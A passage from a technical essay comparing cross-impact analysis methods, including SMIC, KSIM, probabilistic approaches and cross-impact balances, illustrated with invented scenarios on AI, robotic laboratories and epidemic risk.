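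If the analyst does want conditional probabilities, some of the experts' estimates have to change when they conflict. The simplest way is to ask the experts again. Norman Dalkey and Murray Turoff each proposed a mathematical method in the early 1970s, and Duperrin and Godet followed with SMIC in 1974. Two newer methods from Aalto University in Finland differ mainly in which answers they preserve.

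| Approach | How it handles a conflict | What it preserves | What it alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the experts again | They see the conflict and decide | The meaning of every entry | The answers they choose to revise |
| Dalkey | Resolves inconsistencies before calculating scenarios | The reading of entries as conditional probabilities | Entries that conflict |
| Turoff | Infers links from how a person's views shift | The person's answers | The meaning of the entries |
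| SMIC | Finds the scenario probabilities that fit best | The rules of probability | Possibly any answer |
| Salo and colleagues | Calculates the permitted range for each new answer | Accepted answers, as exact figures or ranges | Nothing automatically, but a new answer must fit the earlier ones |
| Roponen and Salo | Finds the scenario probabilities that fit best | Initial probabilities | Cross-impacts |

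The experts could remove the conflict between events 1 and 2 in the sample matrix by lowering P(1|2) from 0.60 to 0.31, by raising P(2|1) from 0.50 to 0.96, or by keeping both conditional probabilities and raising the initial probability of event 1 from 0.25 to 0.48. These changes describe very different beliefs. Gordon thought that only the participants could choose among them, and he regarded what they learned by choosing as one of the main benefits of the method. That seems right when the panel is available and the matrix is small. But with 40 events there are 780 pairs to reconcile, and fixing one may make another inconsistent.

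Some programs revise the initial probabilities automatically. *Cross-impact analysis experimentation using two techniques to revise marginal probabilities* tested doing this with the Monte Carlo method and with a difference equation, which adjusts the probabilities step by step. It examined how the revisions changed the ranking of events by their expected impact.

Revising the initial probabilities cannot make the sample matrix consistent. For any three events, multiplying the conditional probabilities around the loop must give the same result in both directions, whatever the initial probabilities are. Going from event 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 gives 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.045, while going the other way gives 0.85 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.255, so at least one of these six entries has to change. Analysts can use this quick check to see whether revising the initial probabilities could help.

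### The methods of the 1970s

*The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975) includes chapters on both early mathematical treatments. Dalkey's chapter covers consistent systems of probabilities, then how to resolve inconsistencies, and only then scenarios. Roponen and Salo explain that, given a consistent matrix, the method computes a set of scenario probabilities that agrees with it. Resolving inconsistencies before computing scenario probabilities prevents the problem described above, where averaging in a simulation hides a conflict. Jackson and Lawton also set out the requirements that a set of probabilities must meet, and their misgivings about how people were using the method.

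Turoff started from a different problem. According to Turoff and Banuls (2011), the events of interest usually have no history from which to calculate a probability. The analyst records a person's initial view, asks the person to suppose the outcome of one event is certain, and notes how the rest of the view changes. A computer then infers the causal links and builds a consistent model for that person or for a group. Schindler classes this approach as "assumed consistency". The analyst assumes that a thoughtful person's answers are consistent and looks for a model that reproduces them.

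This approach lets people keep every answer, but it treats careless answers the same as considered ones. Turoff's rule for scenarios is also unsuitable for catastrophes. According to Gordon, it assumed that events with a probability of at least 0.5 occurred and that all others did not, so an epidemic with a probability of 0.3 would never appear in a scenario.

In SMIC, experts estimate each event's initial probability, its probability if another event occurs, and its probability if that other event does not occur. With four events, that makes 28 questions, compared with 16 if the third kind is left out. The extra answers can reveal mistakes early. Suppose an expert gives event 1 a probability of 0.25, and event 2 a probability of 0.40 overall and 0.50 if event 1 occurs. The probability of event 2 without event 1 must then be about 0.37, so if the expert says 0.20, at least one of the four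 answers is wrong.

SMIC then uses optimisation to find probabilities for complete scenarios that obey the rules and stay as close as possible to the answers. A simple version shows what this does to an individual judgement. If it keeps the initial probabilities of events 1 and 2 and minimises the total squared distance from the two joint probabilities, 0.125 and 0.24, the best fit is their midpoint, 0.1825.

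Random ordering produced the same figure. The optimisation is more transparent, since the analyst can compare the original answers with the fitted ones. But the figure is a compromise halfway between two answers, and there may be no reason to think it is true. If one expert misread a question, for example, it would be better to use the other expert's answer.

### The newer probabilistic methods

Salo and colleagues try to prevent conflicts by defining each cross-impact as the ratio P(A|B)/P(A), which by Bayes' rule equals P(B|A)/P(B). One number therefore covers both directions, so the conflict between events 1 and 2 cannot occur, and ten events need 45 cross-impacts instead of 90. The ratio also provides a quick check on the two events' initial probabilities, because neither can exceed one divided by the ratio. For the epidemic survey, the ratio is 1.5/0.3, or 5, which again limits the probability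 of the AI result to 20 per cent.

The method treats each answer as a constraint on the probabilities of all possible scenarios. Before each question, the program calculates the lowest and highest answers that are consistent with the earlier ones. Experts can give a range instead of a single figure. At the end, the program reports the lowest and highest risk that the answers allow, rather than picking one set of scenario probabilities.

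Salo and colleagues illustrate this with a nuclear waste repository in Belgium. They combine nine factors, such as earthquakes and cracks, into 1,152 scenarios and calculate an upper bound on the probability that radiation exposure exceeds a safety threshold. The figures are illustrative and do not describe the safety of the real site. Using only the probabilities of single factors, the upper bound was 0.576. Adding the cross-impacts between linked factors lowered it to 0.571, and adding the statement that six of the factors were almost independent lowered it to 0.427.

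Stating which factors are unrelated lowered the risk estimate far more than describing the links did, because the program has to allow for the worst possible connection between any pair it has no information about. An empty cell is therefore very different from a cell marked "no effect". In the small matrix on AI and biology, nine of the twelve cells are "no effect" or close to it. Those entries would do much to keep the risk estimate down, so they need as much justification as the 2.3 entry.

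Protecting the early answers can also preserve errors in them. When an expert's tenth answer falls outside the permitted range, the mistake may actually be in the third, and the program cannot identify which answer is wrong. The calculations also become difficult with many factors, and the method cannot combine answers that already conflict.

Roponen and Salo designed their method to handle inconsistent answers from experts. It keeps the initial probabilities fixed and looks for scenario probabilities that match the stated cross-impacts as closely as possible. In their study of 3D printing for the Finnish Defence Forces, experts rated cross-impacts from −3 to 3, and the program converted these ratings into multipliers from 1/3 to 3. One set of ratings implied that stable growth in the industry would make some levels of printing cost more likely and none less likely. This is impossible because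 exactly one level must occur, so their probabilities must add up to 1. The program still produced probabilities for all 177,147 scenarios in 3.9 seconds on a laptop.

The method is fast because it adds factors one at a time, so the order matters here too. Factors added early probably influence the result more, so Roponen and Salo advise starting with those that later factors do not affect. Many different sets of scenario probabilities may also fit the answers equally well. Their program starts its search from equal probabilities, so its result tends to be close to an even spread.

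For catastrophes, the measure of fit is a greater concern. The program minimises squared differences between joint probabilities, and for a rare event these differences are tiny whatever the experts say. If A has a 10 per cent chance and B has 0.3 per cent, their joint probability is 0.03 per cent if they are unrelated and 0.15 per cent if A makes B five times as likely. Ignoring that fivefold effect would add no more squared error than changing the joint probability of two common events from 0.24 to 0.2412. When answers conflict, the fit could therefore badly distort the link to the epidemic for a trivial improvement elsewhere.

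Roponen and Salo offer two ways to list the entries that the program has changed most, by the change in the joint probability or by the change in the multiplier. Only the list based on the multiplier would reliably show the analyst a problem like this.

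## Risks that need several technologies or feed back on AI

Each cell in a cross-impact matrix covers only two events, so an expert can answer every question honestly and within the rules of probability without revealing whether two technologies compound.

### Two worlds with the same matrix

Suppose A (AI lets untrained people complete difficult laboratory work) and R (robotic laboratories accept orders that nobody reviews) each have a 50 per cent chance, and neither affects the other. The table gives the chance of a human-caused epidemic, B, in two possible worlds. All the figures are invented. The last column shows what the usual program calculates by multiplying odds ratios.

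| | First world | Second world | Multiplied odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| B with neither A nor R | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| B with only one of them | 1.5% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| B with both | 3.5% | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| **Overall chance of B** | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| **B if A occurs** | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| **B if R occurs** | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The experts supply only the figures in the last three rows, which are the same in both worlds. The cells for the reverse direction also match, since the probability of A given B is 62.5 per cent in both. But the extra risk requires both technologies in the first world, whereas the technologies are substitutes in the second.

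The program can't distinguish between the worlds either. The rise from 2 to 2.5 per cent is an odds ratio of 1.26, and applying it twice gives 3.1 per cent for both technologies together. That is slightly more than the 2.6 per cent given by adding the program's separate effects, so an analyst would report mild compounding when the truth is either strong compounding or none.

The difference matters most once one of the technologies has arrived. If A has happened, preventing R cuts the risk from 3.5 to 1.5 per cent in the first world and has no effect in the second. The program wrongly predicts a cut from 3.1 to 1.9 per cent in both. Before anyone knows whether A happens, preventing R lowers the risk from 2 to 1.5 per cent in both worlds, so an ordinary policy run gives the right answer. But preventing A as well lowers the risk to 0.5 per cent in the second world and has no further effect in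 the first.

If the chance of B with both technologies is *b* per cent, the chance with A alone must be 5 − *b* per cent, because B averages 2.5 per cent across the futures with A and R occurs in half of those. The chance with R alone is the same, and the chance with neither is *b* − 2 per cent. No chance can be negative, so *b* can be anything from 2 to 5. If neither technology ever reduces the risk, *b* lies between 2.5 and 3.5, and the two worlds in the table are the ends of that range.

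The analyst could settle the matter by asking either how likely B is with both technologies or how likely it is with neither.

Asking only isolated questions, where the expert assumes that no other event happens, does not solve the problem. In the first world, the expert would give 1.5 per cent for B with neither technology, with A alone and with R alone, so both technologies would look harmless. In the second world, the answers would be 0.5, 2.5 and 2.5 per cent, and multiplying the odds ratios would put the risk with both at 11.6 per cent, when the true risk is 2.5 per cent.

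### Asking about three events

One remedy is to add "A and R both happen" to the list as a separate event. Its probability is 25 per cent, and the probability of B given this event is 3.5 per cent in the first world and 2.5 per cent in the second.

The program should work out the combined event "A and R" from whether A and R have occurred, rather than draw it at random. The combined event starts at 25 per cent and rises to 50 if either A or R occurs, an odds ratio of 3 for each. When both have occurred, the multiplied odds give it a 75 per cent chance, so in a quarter of those plays a random draw would wrongly record that it had not happened. The program should also use the expert's answer for B in place of the multiplied odds. Otherwise it would count the effects on B twice, once through the separate cells and once through the new one.

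The analyst could also leave the list unchanged and ask directly for the chance of B given two other events, but doing this for every combination would take a long time. In a matrix of ten events, each event has 36 possible pairs of causes, which adds 360 questions to the 90 pairwise ones. At two minutes each, the added questions would take 12 hours. Forty events would need 29,640 such questions, or nearly 1,000 hours.

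Schindler reports that Sarin, who developed a version of the method that builds scenarios one event at a time, thought the earlier answers often limit these higher-order interactions so tightly that nobody needs to estimate them. In the example, the chance that A, R and B all happen must lie between 0.5 and 1.25 per cent. For a rare harm, a range that is narrow in percentage points can still be wide as a ratio, and here the risk with both technologies could be anywhere from 2 to 5 per cent.

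Including selected triples takes little extra work. The small matrix on AI and biology needs only four extra answers, because its dates are staggered and only B has several causes. Three cover the pairs among A, R and M (the sale of unscreened DNA synthesisers), and the fourth covers all three together.

It is worth asking experts about the pair A and R because there are good arguments for either world. AI coaching and a robotic laboratory can both make up for a lack of manual skill, so someone who has one may gain little from the other. But a robot still needs sensible instructions, and a novice might be able to write them only with AI. An expert who has considered only the first argument could give the same pairwise answers as one who has considered only the second.

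A trial could measure the interaction between AI and robots by comparing four groups of people: one with neither aid, one with AI, one with access to robots and one with both. Estimating how far the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects takes about four times as many people as estimating the difference between two groups with the same precision. A trial like Active Site's would therefore need roughly 600 people instead of 153.

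### When the effects come back round

AI might speed up the production of robots, more robots might expand the production of chips, and more chips might speed up AI. The standard matrix can hold all three links, but each event happens at most once. If the program decides the AI event first, then the robots, then the chips, the chips can't affect the AI event because it has already been decided.

The strength of a feedback loop depends on the product of its links. As an invented example, which assumes some agreed measure of AI, suppose that a 10 per cent improvement in AI raises robot production by 5 per cent, that 10 per cent more robots means 4 per cent more chips, and that 10 per cent more chips improves AI by 6 per cent. The product of these links is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12, so an initial 10 per cent improvement returns as a further 1.2 per cent, then 0.144, and so on. The total approaches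 10/(1 − 0.12), or about 11.4 per cent, so this loop adds little to the initial improvement.

A product of 0.8 would turn the initial 10 per cent into 50 per cent, and a product of 0.9 would turn it into 100 per cent. At 1 or above, the total keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. Strong loops therefore need much better estimates than weak ones, since an error of about an eighth in one link can double the result. The evidence on AI, robots and factories is far less precise than that. A loop that takes six years to complete can also have little effect before a deadline three years away.

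An analyst can include a feedback loop in the matrix by treating each factor in each year as a separate event. Three factors over five years make 15 events and 210 pairwise questions. Allowing effects to run only from one year to the next reduces the questions to 36, and assuming that the links stay the same every year reduces them to nine.

### KSIM

Julius Kane's KSIM, a simulation method from 1972, makes that last assumption and replaces events with trends. Each trend has a value between 0 and 1, its share of some maximum. The analyst gives the starting values and a matrix of positive and negative coefficients. At each step the program updates every trend with the formula that Schindler reproduces:

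x(t + Δt) = x(t)^P, where P = (1 + Δt × N)/(1 + Δt × G)

Here G is the sum of the positive impacts on the trend, N is the total size of the negative impacts, and Δt is the length of the time step. Each impact is a coefficient times the current value of the trend that causes it, so a trend has more influence as it grows. When the positive impacts are larger, P is below 1, and raising a fraction to a power below 1 makes it bigger. Values near 0 or 1 change slowly, which gives the S-shaped curve common in the spread of new technologies.

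A trend can also affect itself. In Kane's example about car transport, car use starts at 0.8, speed at 0.5 and cost at 0.2. The analyst enters the links as rows of plus and minus signs, which the program converts to whole numbers.

For the AI loop, suppose each of the three links has a coefficient of +1 and each step is a year. Robot production starts at 0.10 and AI at 0.40. In the first year, P for robots is 1/(1 + 0.40) = 0.714, so robot production rises to 0.10 to the power 0.714, or 0.19. Later years in this invented example are calculated the same way.

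| Year | AI | Robot production | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Over five years, the feedback from chips to AI changes AI a great deal but has little effect on chip production. In a run without that link, AI stays at 0.40, robot production reaches 0.65 instead of 0.79, and chip production reaches 0.73 instead of 0.76.

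KSIM's longer-run results are less believable. All three trends keep rising towards 1, as they would with any positive coefficients. Cutting every coefficient to 0.1 would slow the rise roughly tenfold but not change where it ends. KSIM therefore can't show whether a loop is weak, like the one above that adds 1.4 percentage points and stops, or runaway.

*The Equilibria of KSIM Models* (White, 1981) confirmed mathematically that the method is biased towards outcomes where every variable ends at its minimum or maximum. White concluded that it is unsuitable, even for rough exploration, for systems that regulate themselves at some level in between. An analyst can sometimes force a middle value. In the example, AI settles at 0.5 if it has an effect of −2 on itself, but the analyst's choice of that number largely determines the result.

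KSIM's scale is another weakness. Robot production of 0.5 means half of a maximum that the modeler chooses. If that maximum were ten times higher, the same robots would start at 0.01 instead of 0.1, and the curve would be different. Panula-Ontto (2016), in *AXIOM Method for Cross-Impact Modeling and Analysis*, argues that such abstract variables make it hard to draw clear recommendations. KSIM also gives no probability for an epidemic or any other event. Lipinski and Tydeman (1979), in *Cross-impact analysis*, extended KSIM to include events as well as trends.

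Panula-Ontto also notes that KSIM's links stay the same throughout a run, but thinks changing the matrix periodically would be easy. Recent work on cross-impact balances (CIB), the scoring method, does something similar. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) draws a slightly different matrix for each run or period to allow for uncertainty in the scores. *Beyond Consistent Scenarios* (2026) finds that feedback can push a factor the wrong way before it moves to its final state, which can't be seen by reading the scores one at a time. The timing is less certain because the analyst chooses the period used to calibrate the model.

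### Joining the matrix to a simulation

System dynamics, a way of simulating quantities that affect each other through feedback loops, is a more flexible alternative to KSIM. The modeller writes an equation for each quantity, such as how many robots factories add and scrap each year, and a computer solves them step by step. The model includes unexpected events only if the modeller adds them. John Stover added them using a cross-impact matrix in a 1975 simulation of Uruguay's economy, an approach known as probabilistic system dynamics.

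In a combined model, events can affect trends and each other, and trends can affect events. In each simulated year, the program could take these steps:

1. It updates the trends from the equations.
2. It adjusts the probability of each event to the new trends.
3. It draws random numbers to decide which events happen that year.
4. It changes the equations, and the odds of later events, to reflect what happened.

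The timing of an event affects the result. Suppose chip production grows by 20 per cent a year, and an export ban would cut that to 5 per cent. After five years without a ban, production is 2.49 times its starting level. With a ban at the end of the second year it is 1.67 times, and with a ban at the end of the fourth it is 2.18 times. If the ban has a 10 per cent chance each year, it happens within five years in 41 per cent of runs. A single entry for "export ban affects chip production" would not distinguish between these cases.

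Gordon regarded simulation as one of the most promising methods to combine with cross-impact analysis, partly because outside events can then change the structure of the model. For AI and manufacturing, the equations are difficult to specify because they need growth rates and delays as well as odds ratios, and most of the evidence on these links supports only the direction of the effect. A simulation could still help show which link has to be strong before the loop matters, but its forecast for a particular year would deserve little trust.

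### Thresholds

A yes-or-no event doesn't distinguish between results on the same side of its threshold. Event A requires a success rate of at least 25 per cent among novices with AI, so 24 per cent counts as a failure and 50 per cent counts the same as 25.

This affects the best-supported entry in the small matrix. Its odds ratio of 2.3 assumes a success rate of 25 per cent, at which Parry and colleagues' forecasters put the chance of a large outbreak at 0.7 per cent. But A also covers a success rate of 50 per cent, at which they put the chance at 1.3 per cent. If the two rates were equally likely once A had occurred (an invented assumption), the average chance would be 1.0 per cent and the odds ratio 3.4. The analyst should either ask about the whole range above 25 per cent or split A into two levels.

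Crossing some thresholds changes how everything else interacts. For example, a factory that needs one worker for every ten robots is limited by hiring, but once it needs no workers, it is limited by parts and electricity instead. One set of links can't describe both situations. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (2026) handles this in CIB by keeping a separate matrix for each regime, or prevailing state of affairs, and using whichever fits the current period. This requires experts to fill in another matrix, about conditions that nobody has yet seen.

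### Severity

Because B is defined by a threshold, it does not distinguish an epidemic that kills 100,001 people from one that kills 50 million. Suppose B has a 0.3 per cent chance, and that nine in ten such epidemics would kill 200,000 people and the tenth would kill 20 million. Expected deaths would be about 6,500. If a new technology raised the share that would kill 20 million to two in ten, expected deaths would rise to about 12,500. The chance of B would still be 0.3 per cent, so the correct entry for that technology would be "no effect".

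A cross-impact entry can even show a risk falling when the expected harm is rising. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how AI might make fewer errors than the systems it replaces but cause larger accidents, because so many other systems depend on it. If the yearly chance of a serious accident fell from 10 to 2 per cent while the deaths in each accident rose from 5 to 100, the odds ratio would be 0.18. That would look like a large improvement in safety, but expected deaths would have risen from 0.5 to 2 a year.

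Bales argues more broadly that separate harms from AI, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and easier access to weapons, could interact until they amount to a catastrophe. Bales defines harms as interacting when their combined harm is much greater than the sum of what each would do alone. Harms can interact in this sense even if none of them makes another more likely.

Suppose a city has 1,000 free hospital beds. An outbreak would fill 600 of them, and so would an explosion at an automated factory. The city has enough beds for either one alone, but if both happen at once, 200 people go without. If the outbreak and the explosion are independent, the analyst correctly enters "no effect" in every cell between them. To capture the danger, the analyst has to add "hospitals run out of beds" as an event. That event requires both of the others, which brings back the problem of the two worlds.

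Attributing the harm is also difficult. Preventing either the outbreak or the explosion would spare all 200 people, so crediting each measure with 200 and adding them up would give a total of 400. Bales warns about this kind of double counting.

Panula-Ontto's AXIOM method can represent severity because it replaces yes-or-no events with statements that can take several states, each with its own probability and effects. B could have four states: no epidemic above 100,000 deaths, up to 1 million, up to 10 million, and more. The states have to exclude each other and should cover nearly every possibility. For each of the eight combinations of A, R and M, an expert would give three probabilities, and the fourth would follow because all four add up to 1. The 24 answers would take 48 minutes at two minutes each, and would cover both severity and every interaction among the three technologies.

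## Scoring influences instead of estimating probabilities

Many of the links between AI, robotics and manufacturing have a known direction but no reliable number. The cross-impact balances (CIB) method can still include these links because it uses scores instead of probabilities. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed it in 2001 to avoid practical problems in older versions of cross-impact analysis, and published a detailed description in 2006.

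### How the scoring works

The analyst divides the subject into descriptors, such as public access to AI models, and lists the states each can take, such as open or restricted. For every pair of states from different descriptors, experts score the direct influence of one on the other, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes).

A scenario consists of one state for each descriptor. To test a scenario, the analyst adds up the scores that each possible state receives from the states in the scenario. The total is that state's impact sum. The scenario is consistent if every descriptor is in the state with the highest impact sum, or tied for it. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, writes this as an inequality that must hold for every descriptor *j* and each of its possible states *l*:

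Σᵢ C(zᵢ → zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ C(zᵢ → l)

Here zᵢ is the state of descriptor *i* in the scenario, and C is the score for the influence of one state on another.

When a scenario fails the test, a procedure called succession tries to repair it. The program switches every failing descriptor to its best-supported state and tests again. These switches often cause new conflicts, so the repair may take several rounds. The program eventually reaches either a consistent scenario, which no longer changes, or a repeating cycle of scenarios. Both are attractors, and an attractor's weight is the number of starting combinations that lead to it, including its own members.

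A computer can test every combination in a fairly large matrix. For example, the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes a model of global crises with ten descriptors of three to five states each, which gives between 59,049 and about 9.8 million combinations.

### An example that never settles

This invented example has three descriptors: access to AI models (open or restricted), access to robotic laboratories (open or vetted) and incidents of accident or misuse (frequent or rare). The table gives the scores for the first state of each descriptor. The second state has the same score with the opposite sign.

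| Influence of | on open AI | on open laboratories | on frequent incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open AI | – | +1 | +2 |
| Restricted AI | – | −1 | −2 |
| Open laboratories | +1 | – | +1 |
| Vetted laboratories | −1 | – | −1 |
| Frequent incidents | −3 | −2 | – |
| Rare incidents | +2 | +1 | – |

In one scenario, AI and laboratories are both open and incidents are frequent. The open state of AI receives +1 from the open laboratories and −3 from the incidents, a sum of −2. The restricted state therefore has a sum of +2. The scenario is inconsistent because it assumes open AI while the influences favour restricted AI. The next table shows the same test for all eight combinations. A positive sum favours the first state and a negative sum favours the second.

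| Scenario (AI, laboratories, incidents) | Sum for open AI | Sum for open laboratories | Sum for frequent incidents | Next scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, open, frequent | −2 | −1 | +3 | Restricted, vetted, frequent |
| Restricted, vetted, frequent | −4 | −3 | −3 | Restricted, vetted, rare |
| Restricted, vetted, rare | +1 | 0 | −3 | Open, vetted, rare |
| Open, vetted, rare | +1 | +2 | +1 | Open, open, frequent |
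| Open, open, rare | +3 | +2 | +3 | Open, open, frequent |
| Open, vetted, frequent | −4 | −1 | +1 | Restricted, vetted, frequent |
| Restricted, open, frequent | −2 | −3 | −1 | Restricted, vetted, rare |
| Restricted, open, rare | +3 | 0 | −1 | Open, open, rare |

None of the eight is consistent. The first four rows form a cycle, and the other four lead into it, so the cycle has a weight of eight. In the cycle, incidents bring restrictions, the restrictions make incidents rare, and people then see less need for the restrictions and relax them. This is a plausible account of regulation that would be hard to find by looking at one cell at a time.

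The steps of the cycle depend on the succession rule. Weimer-Jehle describes four rules. The usual one switches every failed descriptor at once. Another switches only the descriptor with the largest conflict, which turns the four-step cycle into a six-step one. A third always switches the fastest-changing descriptor that has a conflict. If incidents change fastest and laboratories slowest, this rule gives two separate cycles with a weight of four each. Laboratories stay open throughout one cycle and vetted throughout the other. The choice of rule can change the cycles and their weights, but never which scenarios are consistent.

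### Changing one score

Suppose a law keeps AI restricted however rare incidents become. The analyst represents this by changing the effect of rare incidents on open AI from +2 to 0. In the scenario with restricted AI, vetted laboratories and rare incidents, the sum for open AI falls from +1 to −1, so AI now stays restricted. That scenario is now the only consistent one, and all eight starting combinations lead to it.

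The scenario passes the consistency test only because of a tie. Restricted AI adds one point to vetted laboratories, and rare incidents add one point to open laboratories. Weimer-Jehle calls such a scenario marginally consistent. If the experts had scored the effect of rare incidents on open laboratories as +2 instead of +1, the matrix would again have no consistent scenario.

If an analyst published only the consistent scenario, the reassuring result would depend on one point in one cell of the matrix. Rerunning the matrix with slightly different scores would reveal this, and readers should probably expect at least that check.

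### Consistency is not probability

In an inconsistent scenario, something is under pressure to change, according to the scores. Such a scenario isn't necessarily impossible, because the world must always be in one of the eight combinations, and none of them is consistent in the original matrix.

A consistent scenario may still be unlikely. In the revised matrix, every starting combination leads to the same scenario, but that does not make the scenario certain. A scenario's weight counts all starting combinations equally, including ones that nobody expects. The weight also depends on how the analyst defines the states. Splitting "rare incidents" into "few" and "none" would add four starting combinations and could change the weights without any change in the world.

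Defenders of CIB can fairly reply that it was never meant to produce probabilities. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* states that its results are neither scenario probabilities nor cautious upper limits on risk. Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, lists as a limitation that the method studies "mental models of reality" and not reality itself. The same book counts traceability as a strength. A critic can see exactly which scores support a scenario, which is harder with a narrative an expert wrote from intuition.

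This is a good defence of CIB as a way to organise a discussion, but it doesn't answer Roponen and Salo's objection that the results can't be used in a probabilistic risk analysis.

### Adding scores

CIB assumes that influences add up, so three weak influences in favour of a state (+1 each) outweigh one moderate influence against it (−2). But experts use the scores to rank influences, and an influence scored 2 need not be exactly twice as strong as one scored 1. If a moderate influence were four times as strong as a weak one, it would outweigh the three weak ones.

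Weimer-Jehle proves that multiplying every score that affects one descriptor by the same positive number leaves the results unchanged. So if an expert on laboratories gives every influence on laboratory access a score twice as large as other experts would, the outcome stays the same. But stretching the scale unevenly can change the outcome, as *Beyond Consistent Scenarios* acknowledges.

Although CIB adds scores, it can represent harms that need two technologies together, because a descriptor changes state only when its sum crosses zero. Weimer-Jehle shows how to build a logical AND from scores. In the example, the analyst could give open AI and open laboratories a score of +1 each on frequent incidents, and restricted AI and vetted laboratories −2 each. Incidents are then frequent only if both are open. If the scores are instead +2 for each open state and −1 for each restricted or vetted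 state, incidents are frequent if either is open.

| AI and laboratories | Sum for frequent incidents if both are needed | Sum if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Both open | +2 | +4 |
| Only one open | −1 | +1 |
| Neither open | −4 | −2 |

In this respect CIB does better than the pairwise probabilities in the previous section, which were identical whether the epidemic needed both technologies or either one was enough. However, the experts must know which case applies before choosing the scores. If they consider one pair at a time and give the second state the opposite sign, as in the main example, they will produce either pattern only by accident.

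The AND rule is also easy to break. If cheap equipment adds +2 to the score for frequent incidents, one open technology is enough to make them frequent, because −1 + 2 is positive. The analyst could raise the other scores to compensate, or add an auxiliary descriptor, "AI and laboratories both open", that influences incidents directly. Some patterns always need an auxiliary descriptor. For example, no set of direct scores can make incidents frequent when exactly one technology is open but rare when both or neither are.

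Weimer-Jehle proves that CIB can reproduce any system with a finite number of states, provided the analyst can add enough auxiliary descriptors and states. Summing scores therefore doesn't limit what the method can represent in principle. The proof is less useful in practice because it doesn't show which extra descriptors the experts need. The scores also don't measure how much the technologies compound a risk, so a sum of +4 does not mean twice as much harm as a sum of +2.

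### Futures that are severe but do not last

The consistency test looks for stable scenarios, but a disaster can be brief. In the revised matrix, suppose that AI and laboratories are open today and incidents are still rare. Succession takes three steps:

1. Incidents become frequent while AI and laboratories are still open.
2. AI becomes restricted and laboratories vetted, but incidents are still frequent.
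3. Incidents become rare, and the scenario stops changing.

The list of consistent scenarios contains only the last of these. If each step with frequent incidents carried a 1 per cent chance of an epidemic, the total chance along the path would be about 2 per cent. The list would leave out this risk, even though an epidemic could happen during the dangerous period before the world reached safety.

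The method suits extremely rare events even less. Suppose the analyst includes the human-caused epidemic from earlier sections as a descriptor with the states "yes" and "no". AI help for novices, unreviewed robotic laboratories and unscreened DNA synthesisers would each add +1 to "yes" and −1 to "no". If all three are present and nothing opposes them, "yes" gets +3 and "no" gets −3, so every consistent scenario with all three technologies includes an epidemic, even if its real chance is below 1 per cent. The analyst could account for the rarity of such epidemics by adding a constant −5 to "yes" and +5 to "no", but then no consistent scenario would include one. Neither version could show the chance of an epidemic rising from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent.

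One reply from defenders is that the analyst should leave the epidemic out, use CIB to describe the surrounding conditions, and estimate the risk under each set of conditions with a separate probabilistic model. Energy researchers similarly use consistent scenarios as inputs to quantitative models. This approach avoids the problem with rare events, but the risk model still has to cover the unstable periods, and somebody still has to decide how likely each set of conditions is.

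Another reply is to relax the test and accept scenarios in which the chosen state scores only slightly below the best one. Weimer-Jehle's book includes a significance threshold for such inconsistencies. In the revised example, the open, open, frequent scenario is inconsistent by four points, because open AI scores −2 and restricted AI scores +2. A tolerance of two points would admit only one more scenario, and incidents are rare in that one too. A tolerance of four would admit the open, open, frequent scenario, but half of all combinations would then pass.

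Analysts can also introduce a surprise deliberately, and Weimer-Jehle's book treats such surprise-driven scenarios as part of the method. In the example, if the analyst held incidents at "frequent", the other descriptors would become restricted AI and vetted laboratories. This helps in planning a response to a danger that somebody has already thought of, but, as Salo and colleagues objected, it gives no way to judge whether the analyst has added enough dangers.

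The best reply may be that the software already finds the cycles and paths, so an analyst can report them alongside the consistent scenarios. Several 2026 papers develop this idea.

### Adding shocks and time paths

*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* takes its matrix from simulated experts and runs CIB period by period from 2025 to 2050. Each period starts from the previous period's result, and random shocks disturb the scores. Repeating the run many times shows whether a consistent scenario persists when the world departs from what the experts described. The standard method can't show this because it uses one fixed set of scores.

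*From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* applies a similar approach to an energy matrix with 15 descriptors of three states each. It separates one-off shocks, different sets of rules, uncertainty about the scores and ordinary random disturbances, with 500 runs for each setup. An analyst can then see which assumptions led to an unusual result. The comparison is only qualitative because several settings change at once between setups.

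The paper also measures how far each path is from consistency. In the runs with a single large shock in 2030, 43 per cent of the periods ended in an inconsistent scenario. The standard list would omit all of these scenarios. The percentage depends partly on a modelling choice, because the program could switch at most seven descriptors in a period and often had to stop before reaching a consistent scenario.

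Another measure, the disequilibrium burden, adds up the inconsistency along a path. The four scenarios on the three-step path above are inconsistent by six, four, six and zero points, so the burden is 16. This shows that the path was unstable but not that it was dangerous, because the first scenario, where incidents are rare, adds as much to the burden as the third, where restrictions are in place but incidents are still frequent. To measure harm, an analyst would have to count the periods with frequent incidents separately.

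The setup that treats the scores as uncertain comes closest to fixing the problem with rare outcomes. The program draws each score from a range that widens over time. Of 500 runs, 14 (2.8 per cent) ended in high emissions, an outcome whose frequency was at or near zero in the other setups. That percentage depends on the width of the ranges, the size of the shocks and the starting point, and many of these choices are conventional or illustrative. The paper describes the outcome as rare within this set of runs, not as a validated estimate of risk. It also warns that simulating expert judgements over time does not make them a tested model of how the world changes.

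### Indirect influence and resistance to change

*Beyond Consistent Scenarios* starts from one consistent scenario and treats each descriptor as a quantity that can move slightly away from its state in that scenario. The other descriptors push it, and a restoring force pulls it back. One can then calculate how a push on one descriptor spreads through the whole matrix, including through chains of several influences.

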